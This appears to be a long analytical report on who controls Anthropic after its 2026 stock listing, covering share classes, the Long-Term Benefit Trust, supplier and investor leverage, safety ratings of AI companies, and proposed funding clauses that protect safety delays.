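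If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before 2026. They wanted them partly for protection from outside shareholders' pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. They had to ask existing shareholders to approve the change (The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*), and enough evidently agreed, although it meant they could never outvote the founders. This suggests that investors could not dictate terms to Anthropic, though shareholders may also worry less about votes when their stakes have multiplied in value.

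### Investors without votes

Seven companies bought $26 billion of stock privately alongside the listing, all of it Class N: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chip maker TSMC. Five of the seven already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners.

Anthropic used non-voting shares long before this. The crypto exchange FTX was an early investor and owned roughly 8% of Anthropic when FTX collapsed in 2022. Its bankruptcy estate then had to sell the shares to whoever would pay. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives one reported figure of $884 million for the 2024 sale to institutional buyers. The shares carried no vote, so FTX's managers, the estate and the buyers gained no say over Anthropic's board. If the shares had carried votes, fraud at an unrelated company could have led to the sale of roughly 8% of the votes in Anthropic.

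Class N stock protects Anthropic less well in a sale like that, because the shares generally become voting Class A stock when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. If Amazon sold its 14.6% stake to pension funds, the funds could vote, but they would share the same 49.9% of the vote with the other Class A shareholders, so the founders would lose no voting power.

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agreements also cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. Each investor can waive its own cap, so Amazon's cap does not protect Anthropic from Amazon. Amazon's 14.6% stake is already above its cap, so either Amazon has waived it or the two percentages use different share counts.

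### How the trust got its majority

Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, so that they can choose directors without considering the share price. The trust gained the right to elect directors in stages. The first director it elected, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined the board in 2024, and since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors.

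The trust has not always used that right. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. That left six directors. The trust had chosen three of them: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Shareholders had elected the other three, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; its president, Daniela Amodei; and Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital.

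Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties, so for at least four months the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others even if all three had agreed. Anthropic may have had trouble finding a suitable replacement, since few people are both qualified to oversee such a company and free of conflicts of interest. Still, the trust exists mainly to choose directors, and it lost its majority because of a single vacancy.

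The trust also had a vacancy when Anthropic listed, with four trustees for five places: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke joined in June 2026 and Stubbs in October. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors by majority vote.

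### Who can override the trust

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. That is probably a large part of why Class E exists, as it otherwise does little. Investors who hold only Class N shares seem to have no part in such a decision.

Giving employees this power is risky because they might use it to protect the value of their shares. At OpenAI in 2023, staff with valuable shares helped reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could do something similar by voting. If the trust's directors held back a model and the share price fell by a third, many employees would be much poorer, and the founders could ask them to vote to overrule the trust.

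But Anthropic's employees could also be the trust's best protection. Many of them joined because they worry about AI, and the founders cannot use this route without them. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employees who join a rival lose their Class E stock. This keeps competitors' staff from voting on Anthropic's future, but it would do little to stop a walkout like the one OpenAI faced, because the stock has no cash value.

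When the founders leave and the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. About a third of the seats will then come up for election each year, so an outsider who bought a majority of the shares could not replace the whole board at one meeting. Big American companies have mostly abandoned this arrangement because it makes directors less responsive to shareholders, which is presumably why Anthropic chose it.

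### The case against the founders

Dyck and colleagues found more alleged fraud at startups whose founders controlled the board, and more class actions at newly listed companies with special voting shares, which Anthropic now has. These findings give investors a reason to object to such shares. They should also worry people who care about safety, because a chief executive who can mislead the board about revenue can also mislead it about a safety test.

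Mark Zuckerberg's votes decide every board seat at Meta, whereas Anthropic's founders do not elect most of its board. This difference limits the founders' power only to the extent that the trust is independent of them, and they have several ways to influence it. They helped select the first trustees, who then chose their successors. The trust must also give advance notice of new trustees to the board's nominating and governance committee, which includes Daniela Amodei. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for this role but exempts companies that a single holder controls. The trust is meant to be independent of management, but its power over the board qualifies Anthropic for the exemption and so makes it easier to put a manager on the committee.

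Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, which have given him irrevocable proxies.

Some investors like founder control. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies listing since 1980 with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed comparable shares by 2.4 points. These shareholder returns help explain why people bought Anthropic's stock, but they are not evidence about safety.

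The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity should make them less greedy, but its effect on risk-taking is less obvious. In the earlier example, a founder became bolder after selling most of her shares because she had cash to fall back on. A founder who gives her shares away gets no cash. If she has no other wealth, a failure would still cost her everything she has left, so she should be about as cautious as before.

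### The case against the trust

Anthropic filed the trust's governing agreement and the founders' agreement with its prospectus in late October. Readers can now check who holds which powers, although the trust's deliberations remain private. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, calls the trust opaque, which was a fair complaint for the three years before the filing. In early October, loops was still asking Anthropic to publish the trust agreement.

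A more serious criticism, from Mowshowitz, is that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic describes the trustees as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, yet none of the current four is known for work in AI safety. They could make up for this by picking directors who understand test results, but Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan did not come from AI safety either. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee, and in a dispute over a dangerous model they would depend heavily on what Anthropic's own researchers told them.

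The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Any board involves that gamble, but shareholders can usually vote out directors they dislike. Nobody outside the trust elects the trustees, so the public would have no easy remedy if they became lazy or too friendly with the founders.

### Delaying a profitable model

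Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would raise its revenue by 10%, but the safety tests have produced a worrying result that would take six weeks to investigate. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. Delaying the release to investigate would therefore cost about $780 million in sales, or more if customers left for a competitor.

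| Who | Could they order the delay? | Could they block it? | How could they punish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Yes | Yes, unless the board overrules him | By moving or dismissing the staff who asked for it |
| Board | Yes | Yes | By dismissing the chief executive |
| Trust | Only through the directors it elects | Only through those directors | By removing them |
| Founders as shareholders | No | No | By voting out the other three directors or, with the employees, overruling the trust |
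| Public shareholders | No | No | By selling their shares or suing |
| Amazon and Google | No | No | By withholding some finance or promoting other models |

In practice, Amodei would probably decide whether to release a model. Frazier had not seen any explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus about who has the final say, whereas OpenAI's safety committee has a written power to halt a release. Bilanz reports that Anthropic's trust can stop company decisions. But the trust's main power is to elect and remove directors, which is slow. If Amodei wanted to release a model within days and the trustees objected, they would have to persuade the directors they elected to overrule him, or replace those directors, before the release.

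The trust may at least get advance warning of some dangers. Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

Shareholders could easily sue Anthropic's directors over a delay, but they would struggle to win. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how directors balance their duties if they own at least $2 million of stock, or 2% of the company if that is less. At the listing price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 Anthropic shares, which thousands of funds could afford. But directors who are well informed and have no personal conflict of interest can lawfully choose a six-week delay over $780 million. Shareholders could sue just as easily over a reckless release, though few would have a financial reason to do so before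 something went wrong.

The founders' votes matter most in a long dispute. The founders cannot order a release through a shareholder vote, but they could replace three directors and try to win over the employees. If the chief executive and founders wanted to delay a release, any outsider would find it very hard to stop them. If they wanted to rush one, the trust's directors would be the only people inside the company with the formal power to stop them.

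### The suppliers' money

Amazon and Google have more power through their contracts than through their shares. In March 2026, Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion more in financing whenever Anthropic asks for it, until the end of 2030. Some of the money depends on Anthropic meeting targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer payment if Anthropic misses them. Anthropic blacked out the targets but said it had historically exceeded them. Amazon promised up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.

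Google's condition rewards growth, so in principle a safety decision that caused a long enough delay could make Anthropic miss a revenue target and lose financing. But Google's purchase at the listing used up half of the $20 billion. The remaining $10 billion is about 4% of the $248 billion that Anthropic would have if it added its listing proceeds to the cash it already held, so Amodei could ignore the threat of losing it. The same clause would have mattered far more in early 2025, when Anthropic was spending about twice its revenue on computing.

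Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and will accept notes, which are promises to pay later, for up to $42 billion of the rent. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% during a "Breach Period", compounded quarterly. If Anthropic deferred $1 billion of rent for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.9 billion at the higher one. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock. If Anthropic drew heavily on the notes, Broadcom would have much more to lose as a lender than to gain as a shareholder, so it would probably prefer that Anthropic be cautious.

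Anthropic has committed to pay its suppliers roughly $900 billion, much more than the finance it can get from them. If it had to pay this in equal amounts until April 2036, when its Amazon contract ends, it would need about $95 billion a year. At the third quarter's rate, its annual revenue is only about $67 billion, so it has to keep growing to pay these bills, whatever its investors want.

Only part of the $900 billion is fixed. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* that the October prospectus listed $269 billion of minimum spending with the three companies. Anthropic can leave those contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. Other commitments are less firm. According to the technology analyst Nick Patience, Anthropic may be able to end a $34.9 billion deal with the cloud company Lambda,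 which missed a deadline, and up to $44.6 billion with the supplier Nscale depends on financing not yet secured.

SpaceX may be the supplier best placed to hurt Anthropic quickly, though it does not appear among Anthropic's main shareholders. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's capacity by 2029, but either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods end in January and March 2027. SpaceX also builds competing models. Its contract could therefore give it more leverage over Anthropic than most investors have, and rules about share classes would not change that leverage.

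Chips seem scarcer than money. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, a case study for the research group Epoch AI, argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on Anthropic's expansion. Patience cites a survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits or lack of capacity had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT. Anthropic can replace an investor who withholds cash more easily than a supplier who withholds a data centre.

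### Google and Amazon on both sides

Google is Anthropic's shareholder, supplier and competitor, so it has conflicting interests when Anthropic delays a model. Suppose the delay costs Anthropic's shareholders $10 billion. Google loses $1.34 billion on its 13.4% stake, but Anthropic still owes it the minimum payments. If customers switch to Google's Gemini models and bring it more than $1.34 billion in profit, Google gains overall from the delay. Google therefore has much less reason to hurry Anthropic than a venture fund with the same stake would.

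Google would profit from Anthropic delaying a model even if the model were harmless, so this incentive does not show that Google favors safety. Google also might not want Anthropic to share safety methods that helped other competitors. Amazon has more to lose from a delay, because it earns fees by reselling Claude and its own models are less prominent.

Amazon also has an unusual right as a lender. When its older interest-free loans to Anthropic fall due, Amazon can deduct what Anthropic owes from payments that Amazon owes Anthropic under some of their commercial contracts. Amazon held $6.2 billion of these loans in October. Some of its notes turned into shares at the listing, which makes this right less important.

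Nobody has produced evidence that Google or Amazon used any of these rights to rush a model or weaken a test, but outsiders would find it hard to tell because much of the contracts is secret. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' filings and found eighteen relationships with suppliers, investors and hosts. Anthropic and the other company named each other in only four. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion.

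### Would Anthropic slow down alone?

Anthropic's statements to investors suggest that it fears its competitors more than its shareholders. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will, on its own initiative, let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had called for a slower pace and warned of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives".

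Anthropic then did slow down by itself, at least a little. On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic wanted better alignment and protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the decision. As in the hypothetical case above, the delay postpones any earnings from the new model.

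Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project want a much longer slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably with international agreement. The group would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate such an agreement. Both could be right about the six weeks. Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead, but the delay may do little to reduce the overall risk because it does not slow Anthropic's competitors.

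A reader commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to alignment and safety. Those researchers could otherwise have helped it catch up in January.

The delay is good evidence that Anthropic's investors either cannot or do not want to prevent a modest slowdown. It is weaker evidence that the trust works, because a chief executive who wants to delay does not need a trust to do so. Anthropic also chose a time when it did not have to ask anyone for more money, because it had just raised more than any company had in a listing.

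It is too early to know what shareholders thought of it, and the share price would be a poor guide. The stock closed at just over $97 on its first day, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), and at $88.91 the next day. Since the stock can fall 8% in a day without any delay, only a much larger fall could be attributed to one. A better test would be a delay long enough to noticeably reduce Anthropic's quarterly revenue while the payments to Amazon and Google continued.

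## Comparison of AI companies by ownership and safety practice

Outside investors do not appear to be the main cause of weak safety at AI companies, because developers that need them less do not have better safety ratings. OpenAI and Anthropic both limit their investors' votes but still depend on outside money. Google and Meta can pay for much of their AI work from advertising, yet Google DeepMind and Meta score below OpenAI and Anthropic in both of the main recent ratings of AI companies' safety practice. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which grew on money from its founder's hedge fund, scores near the bottom of the one rating that covers it.

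### Companies that founders control

Mark Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes (Gioino, 2026). In October 2026, he approved a new class of non-voting shares without calling a shareholders' meeting. His holding companies, which had 56.1% of the votes, consented in writing (Meta, *Schedule 14C*, 2026). A committee of independent directors had recommended the plan.

In January 2027, Meta shareholders are due to receive one non-voting share for each share they already own. If both kinds trade at similar prices, half the value of Zuckerberg's stake will be in non-voting shares. He could sell that half and still control 61% of the votes while owning 6.5% of the company. Gioino notes that he faces a possible $12 billion wealth tax bill in California, which he might otherwise have had to pay by selling voting shares. Union pension funds and other shareholders have sued to stop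 the plan, according to Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*.

Hoffman (2026) points out in *Meta's new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* that Meta can also use the new shares to buy companies, recruit AI researchers or raise cash. It may need the cash soon. In *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*, Rijo (2026) expects Meta to turn to investors on a scale that its advertising business has so far made unnecessary. Investors who bought the new shares would get no vote.

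Elon Musk controls SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular report card on AI companies, reports that xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023, with a stated purpose of helping society and the environment. xAI quietly dropped that status in May 2024 but was still claiming it in court a year later. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion. Musk ran xAI throughout, so he was probably responsible for dropping the benefit status, whatever its investors thought.

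Alphabet's two founders control Google DeepMind through their votes in the parent company. Their control protects it from a hostile investor but doesn't provide an independent check on its managers. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body inside the company, if any, can halt a release without executives' agreement.

Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, reportedly went further than Meta in giving its founder control. *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025) describes a planned $2 billion funding round in which Murati would have one more board vote than all the other directors combined. On a board of five, she would have five votes and the other directors would have four in total. The founding team would also hold shares with 100 times the usual votes.

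Don Butler, a venture investor, told Garfinkle that a fund might accept this because a company like Microsoft would probably pay a billion dollars or two just to hire the team. Investors with a liquidation preference could therefore expect their money back even if the startup failed. That protection also gives investors less reason to monitor the company carefully. Another investor, Nnamdi Okike, objected that the board is pointless if the founder wins every vote, and he expected such deals to remain rare. Garfinkle adds that investors can demand more ordinary terms in later rounds if the company disappoints them.

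The Chinese developers have very different owners. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and funded its early models with the hedge fund's money instead of venture capital. Alibaba is listed in New York and Hong Kong, but a partnership of senior managers nominates most of its directors. Z.ai, a startup formerly called Zhipu, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

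### How the ratings work

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which they explain how they will find and limit catastrophic risks. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies. Their 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and who is responsible for decisions about them.

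A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework didn't mention the subject, 50% if it covered the subject moderately well and 100% if its approach was exemplary. A promise that the company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing so. One researcher first scored governance and another scored everything else, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

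The governance scores are the most relevant to ownership, because they cover who decides, who can challenge a decision, and what auditors and the board check. Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25% and Amazon 21%, compared with a median of 20%. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 75%, so most could improve a lot by adopting practices already in use at other companies. For example, Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median score was zero.

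Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all scored lower than the developers they fund, with Nvidia at 23%. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore probably did not get their stronger governance commitments from these investors, although the investors may have helped in other ways.

The Future of Life Institute's index covers companies' promises and also their conduct, including test results, harmful incidents and the treatment of whistleblowers. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 (C+).

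The index is a partly circular test of ownership because one of its four governance indicators is the company's legal structure. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore get some credit for having legal limits on their shareholders. Without the governance area, Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind would shrink from 0.65 points to roughly 0.5, but the nine companies would stay in the same order. In risk assessment, which includes testing models for dangerous abilities, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+.

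| Company | Who controls or owns it | Governance score of its framework, 2025 | Overall index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust elects most directors; investors supply much of the money | 49% | C+ (2.66) |
| G42 | Owners linked to the Abu Dhabi state, with some outside investors | 38% | Not rated |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation appoints the board; investors supply much of the money | 35% | C (2.28) |
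| Microsoft | Public shareholders, none with a majority | 25% | Not rated |
| Nvidia | Public shareholders, none with a majority | 23% | Not rated |
| Amazon | Public shareholders, none with a majority | 21% | Not rated |
| Naver (South Korea) | Public shareholders, none with a majority | 18% | Not rated |
| SpaceX's AI division (xAI) | Elon Musk | 16% | F (0.65) |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 15% | D+ (1.32) |
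| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, whose two founders hold most of the votes | 12% | C (2.01) |
| Magic | Founders and venture investors | 10% | Not rated |
| Cohere (Canada) | Founders and venture investors | 7% | Not rated |
| Z.ai | Listed in Hong Kong | Not rated | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba, a listed company | Not rated | D- (0.87) |
| DeepSeek | Its founder | Not rated | F (0.47) |
| Mistral (France) | Founders and outside investors | Not rated | F (0.33) |

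### What a dozen companies can show

Meta, xAI and DeepSeek all score badly in the table although a founder controls each of them, so a company can have weak safety practices without powerful outside investors. But Anthropic and OpenAI might have scored even higher without investors, and nobody can observe how they would have scored.

Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Naver, Meta and Google, which could all fund AI from other businesses, had an average governance score of 19%. The five startups that relied on outside investors in 2025 (Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Magic and Cohere) averaged 23%. With so few companies, this difference is weak evidence of a link between ownership and governance. Dividing the eleven companies at random into groups of five and six would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time. Without Anthropic, the startups' average falls to 17%. The comparison leaves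 out G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write.

Published promises may also differ from practice. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a report on its test results, although it had promised in its framework to share them. A company may instead be more careful than its documents suggest. Google DeepMind scored only 12% for governance in 2025, partly because its framework is vague about who makes decisions, but it came third in the index, which also gives credit for research and testing.

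Companies also change their safety commitments. Anthropic's 49% score is for a framework that it replaced in February 2026, after the researchers had finished scoring. The new version has a weaker commitment to pausing development, and the Future of Life Institute has asked Anthropic to reverse that change.

Other differences between the companies could explain the scores. The three Chinese developers have quite different owners but similar grades, and the institute attributes those grades largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' leadership on safety. At Anthropic, the founders cared about safety before they had large investors, and they created both the trust and the safety teams. The trust might therefore have little effect, even though Anthropic has the highest score.

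### Competition

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. The four companies have very different owners but compete with one another, and some now say explicitly that their actions will depend on their competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that these voluntary promises are eroding before governments have found a lasting replacement.

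Stelling and colleagues also criticise companies that measure a model's risk relative to competitors' models. Suppose three developers each promise to add no more risk than models already on the market. If one releases a more dangerous model, the other two can match it without breaking their promises. This could make all three less safe without any pressure from investors.

Umoh observes in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the companies' leaders acknowledge the danger but still compete to build more powerful models. Anthropic's training delay in November shows that a company can sometimes delay on its own despite competition.

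Competition explains why all four companies retreated on safety better than investor pressure does. But the two causes overlap, because investors fund much of the competition. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Without that money, fewer developers might be close enough to the frontier to threaten one another, so these investors may add to the pressure to move quickly without asking any company to do so.

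### Founders and managers

Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the index between December 2025 and July 2026, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Zuckerberg controlled Meta and Musk controlled xAI throughout, so a change of control cannot explain either move. Reviewers noticed that Meta took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after it changed its AI leadership. Meta also published a more detailed safety framework.

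Part of xAI's fall may reflect less disclosure rather than weaker safety, because for the first time it did not answer the institute's survey. But reviewers criticised it for large gaps in its tests and for having no procedure linking dangerous results to release decisions. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

Founder control seems to magnify the founder's own priorities, whether good or bad. Founders hold most of the votes at the parent companies of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but the three received different safety grades of C, D+ and F, respectively. A founder with 61% of the votes can fund careful testing for years or quickly end it, and outside investors could not prevent either decision. This is a reason to worry about founders who don't take the danger seriously.

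### Government demands

The US government has delayed releases more visibly than any investor has. In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the government's request so that officials could assess its capabilities. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited preview.

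Governments can also push companies to loosen their limits. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic lost the contract when it refused. But between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models. Military contracts bring revenue, which investors like, so it is hard to separate government influence from commercial motives. Still, the Pentagon made its demand as a customer, and no investor is known to have made a similar one.

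### Employees

Employees can influence a developer even without a vote, because a competitor would hire many of them at once. When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft in 2023, they wanted the same result as Microsoft, the company's largest investor. In autumn 2026, however, the staff opposed a political campaign that a major venture firm was funding.

The dispute concerned Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had promised it $50 million. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the group campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation. Its other backers included Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm that led the funding round at Thinking Machines,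 and the technology investor Ron Conway.

Brockman told staff that he had no plans to pay the second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes the decision to pressure from employees, based on internal messages. An Arabic newspaper report, *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك".. رئيس "أوبن إيه آي" يرضخ لضغوط* (Emarat Al Youm, 2026), says the company feared losing talented people to Anthropic. If so, competition for staff helped the employees who opposed the campaign, whereas competition over release dates tends to weaken safety.

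Umoh refers to the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit", leaving an organisation, and "voice", trying to change it from inside. The threat of exit probably made the staff's complaints harder to ignore. A researcher who leaves quietly gives up that influence, although former employees can speak more freely in public.

Staff may not be the only reason Brockman stopped funding the super PAC. He also faced intense criticism from outside the company, and the super PAC was already struggling. It reported no new donations for the quarter that ended in September, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Brockman may have welcomed a reason to stop funding it.

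The money was also Brockman's own, so the dispute is weak evidence that staff could stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model. Brockman remained powerful inside the company. In August, he had told its chief revenue officer, only eight months into her job, that her time there was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*.

Employees' own shares are a further complication, as they were in 2023. In *Greg Brockman Brushes Off OpenAI Leadership Changes Amid Shake-Up*, Hunt (2026) mentions a $7 billion tender offer at OpenAI in August 2026, an arrangement that lets employees sell shares before a stock market listing. An employee who has already sold shares worth millions can more easily afford to resign over a safety dispute than one still waiting to sell.

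OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's donation to a campaign against regulation that might reduce the company's profits, which suggests that many of them cared about more than the value of their shares. But stopping the donation cost them almost nothing, whereas a delay for safety reasons could lower the value of their shares.

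## Proposals: terms and investor actions to protect safety commitments

A safety delay can cost an AI developer its next instalment of funding as well as sales. For example, Google can defer some of the money it has promised Anthropic if Anthropic's revenue falls short, and SoftBank could have cut $20 billion from its investment if OpenAI had restructured late. Investors could agree in advance to treat a safety delay differently from a failure to deliver, but no public AI funding agreement appears to do this.

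### A clause for safety delays

Many commercial contracts excuse a company that misses a deadline because of a war, a flood or some other event outside its control. A safety delay would not usually qualify, because the company chooses it. An investment contract would need a separate clause, which might read:

> If the Safety Committee certifies in writing that training or releasing a model could seriously harm people outside the Company, and the Company postpones the work for that reason, every funding deadline moves back by the length of the postponement, up to 180 days in any two years. The Investor may not withhold, reduce or reprice its funding because of the postponement. The Company must show its evidence to an independent evaluator, whom neither party pays directly, within ten days. The extension ends if the evaluator finds that the Committee had no reasonable basis for its certificate.

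Suppose an investor owes $10 billion if the company's annual revenue reaches $40 billion by 31 December. The company holds back a model for six weeks to investigate a bad test result, and its revenue reaches only $38 billion by the deadline. The investor could then keep its $10 billion. A clause extending the deadline by the length of the delay would give the company until 11 February to reach the target.

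A company could abuse this. If sales were weak in November, with $10 billion at stake, its managers would have an incentive to claim a safety problem. They could also present an ordinary engineering delay as a safety delay, since most unfinished models probably have some worrying test result. The evaluator might catch the worst cases, but "no reasonable basis" is an easy standard for the company to meet, so many false claims would succeed. Requiring proof that the model is dangerous would stop these claims, but it would also rule out many honest delays, because companies often delay to find out whether a model is dangerous. The lenient version seems better, since an undeserved extension only makes the investor wait a few more months.

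The investor could get around the clause by giving a different reason for not paying. Funding contracts often let an investor refuse if the business has seriously deteriorated, and a company that has just reported a dangerous test result may look as if it has. The clause also does not stop the investor from paying in full and then staying out of the next round. The 180-day limit could also lead directors to treat day 180 as a deadline for releasing the model.

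### Suppliers who are also shareholders

The clause would not help Anthropic with its bills. During a six-week delay, Anthropic would still owe Amazon and Google about $3.2 billion at the average rate of its minimum spending commitments. A matching clause in the cloud contracts could let Anthropic pay later. Broadcom already accepts notes at 9% interest for some of Anthropic's rent. If Anthropic could defer all $3.2 billion for six months on those terms, it would pay about $150 million in interest. Suppliers might reasonably agree to defer only part of the payment, since Anthropic would still be using much of the capacity for other models.

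A more drastic proposal would bar companies that sell computing capacity to an AI developer from also owning part of that developer. Competition authorities have examined how closely supply and ownership are connected. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. By the FTC's count, the three companies had invested more than $20 billion in these partnerships.

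The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) found that the developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investors' cloud services. One cloud company had claimed publicly that separate teams negotiated its investment and its cloud contract, but internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One cloud company listed the prospect of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. According to a calculation in another document, the cloud company could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if the developer ran out of money. An investor with that fallback has less to lose if the developer takes a bad risk.

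At least one developer also had to offer the same models on its partner's cloud as on its own service, so it could not launch a new model on its own service first. This could make it harder for a developer to be cautious by trying a model with a few of its own customers before selling it widely. An exemption for limited safety trials would fix this with little disadvantage to the cloud company. The FTC's staff did not assess whether any of these terms broke the law, and they withheld many details as trade secrets.

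Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, reviewed several AI partnerships under its merger rules. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. The CMA investigated too late to review that original step, so it could act only if Microsoft had since gained control. It decided that Microsoft had not, partly because OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft for computing. The campaign group Foxglove said the decision showed that the regulator had been "defanged", according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*.

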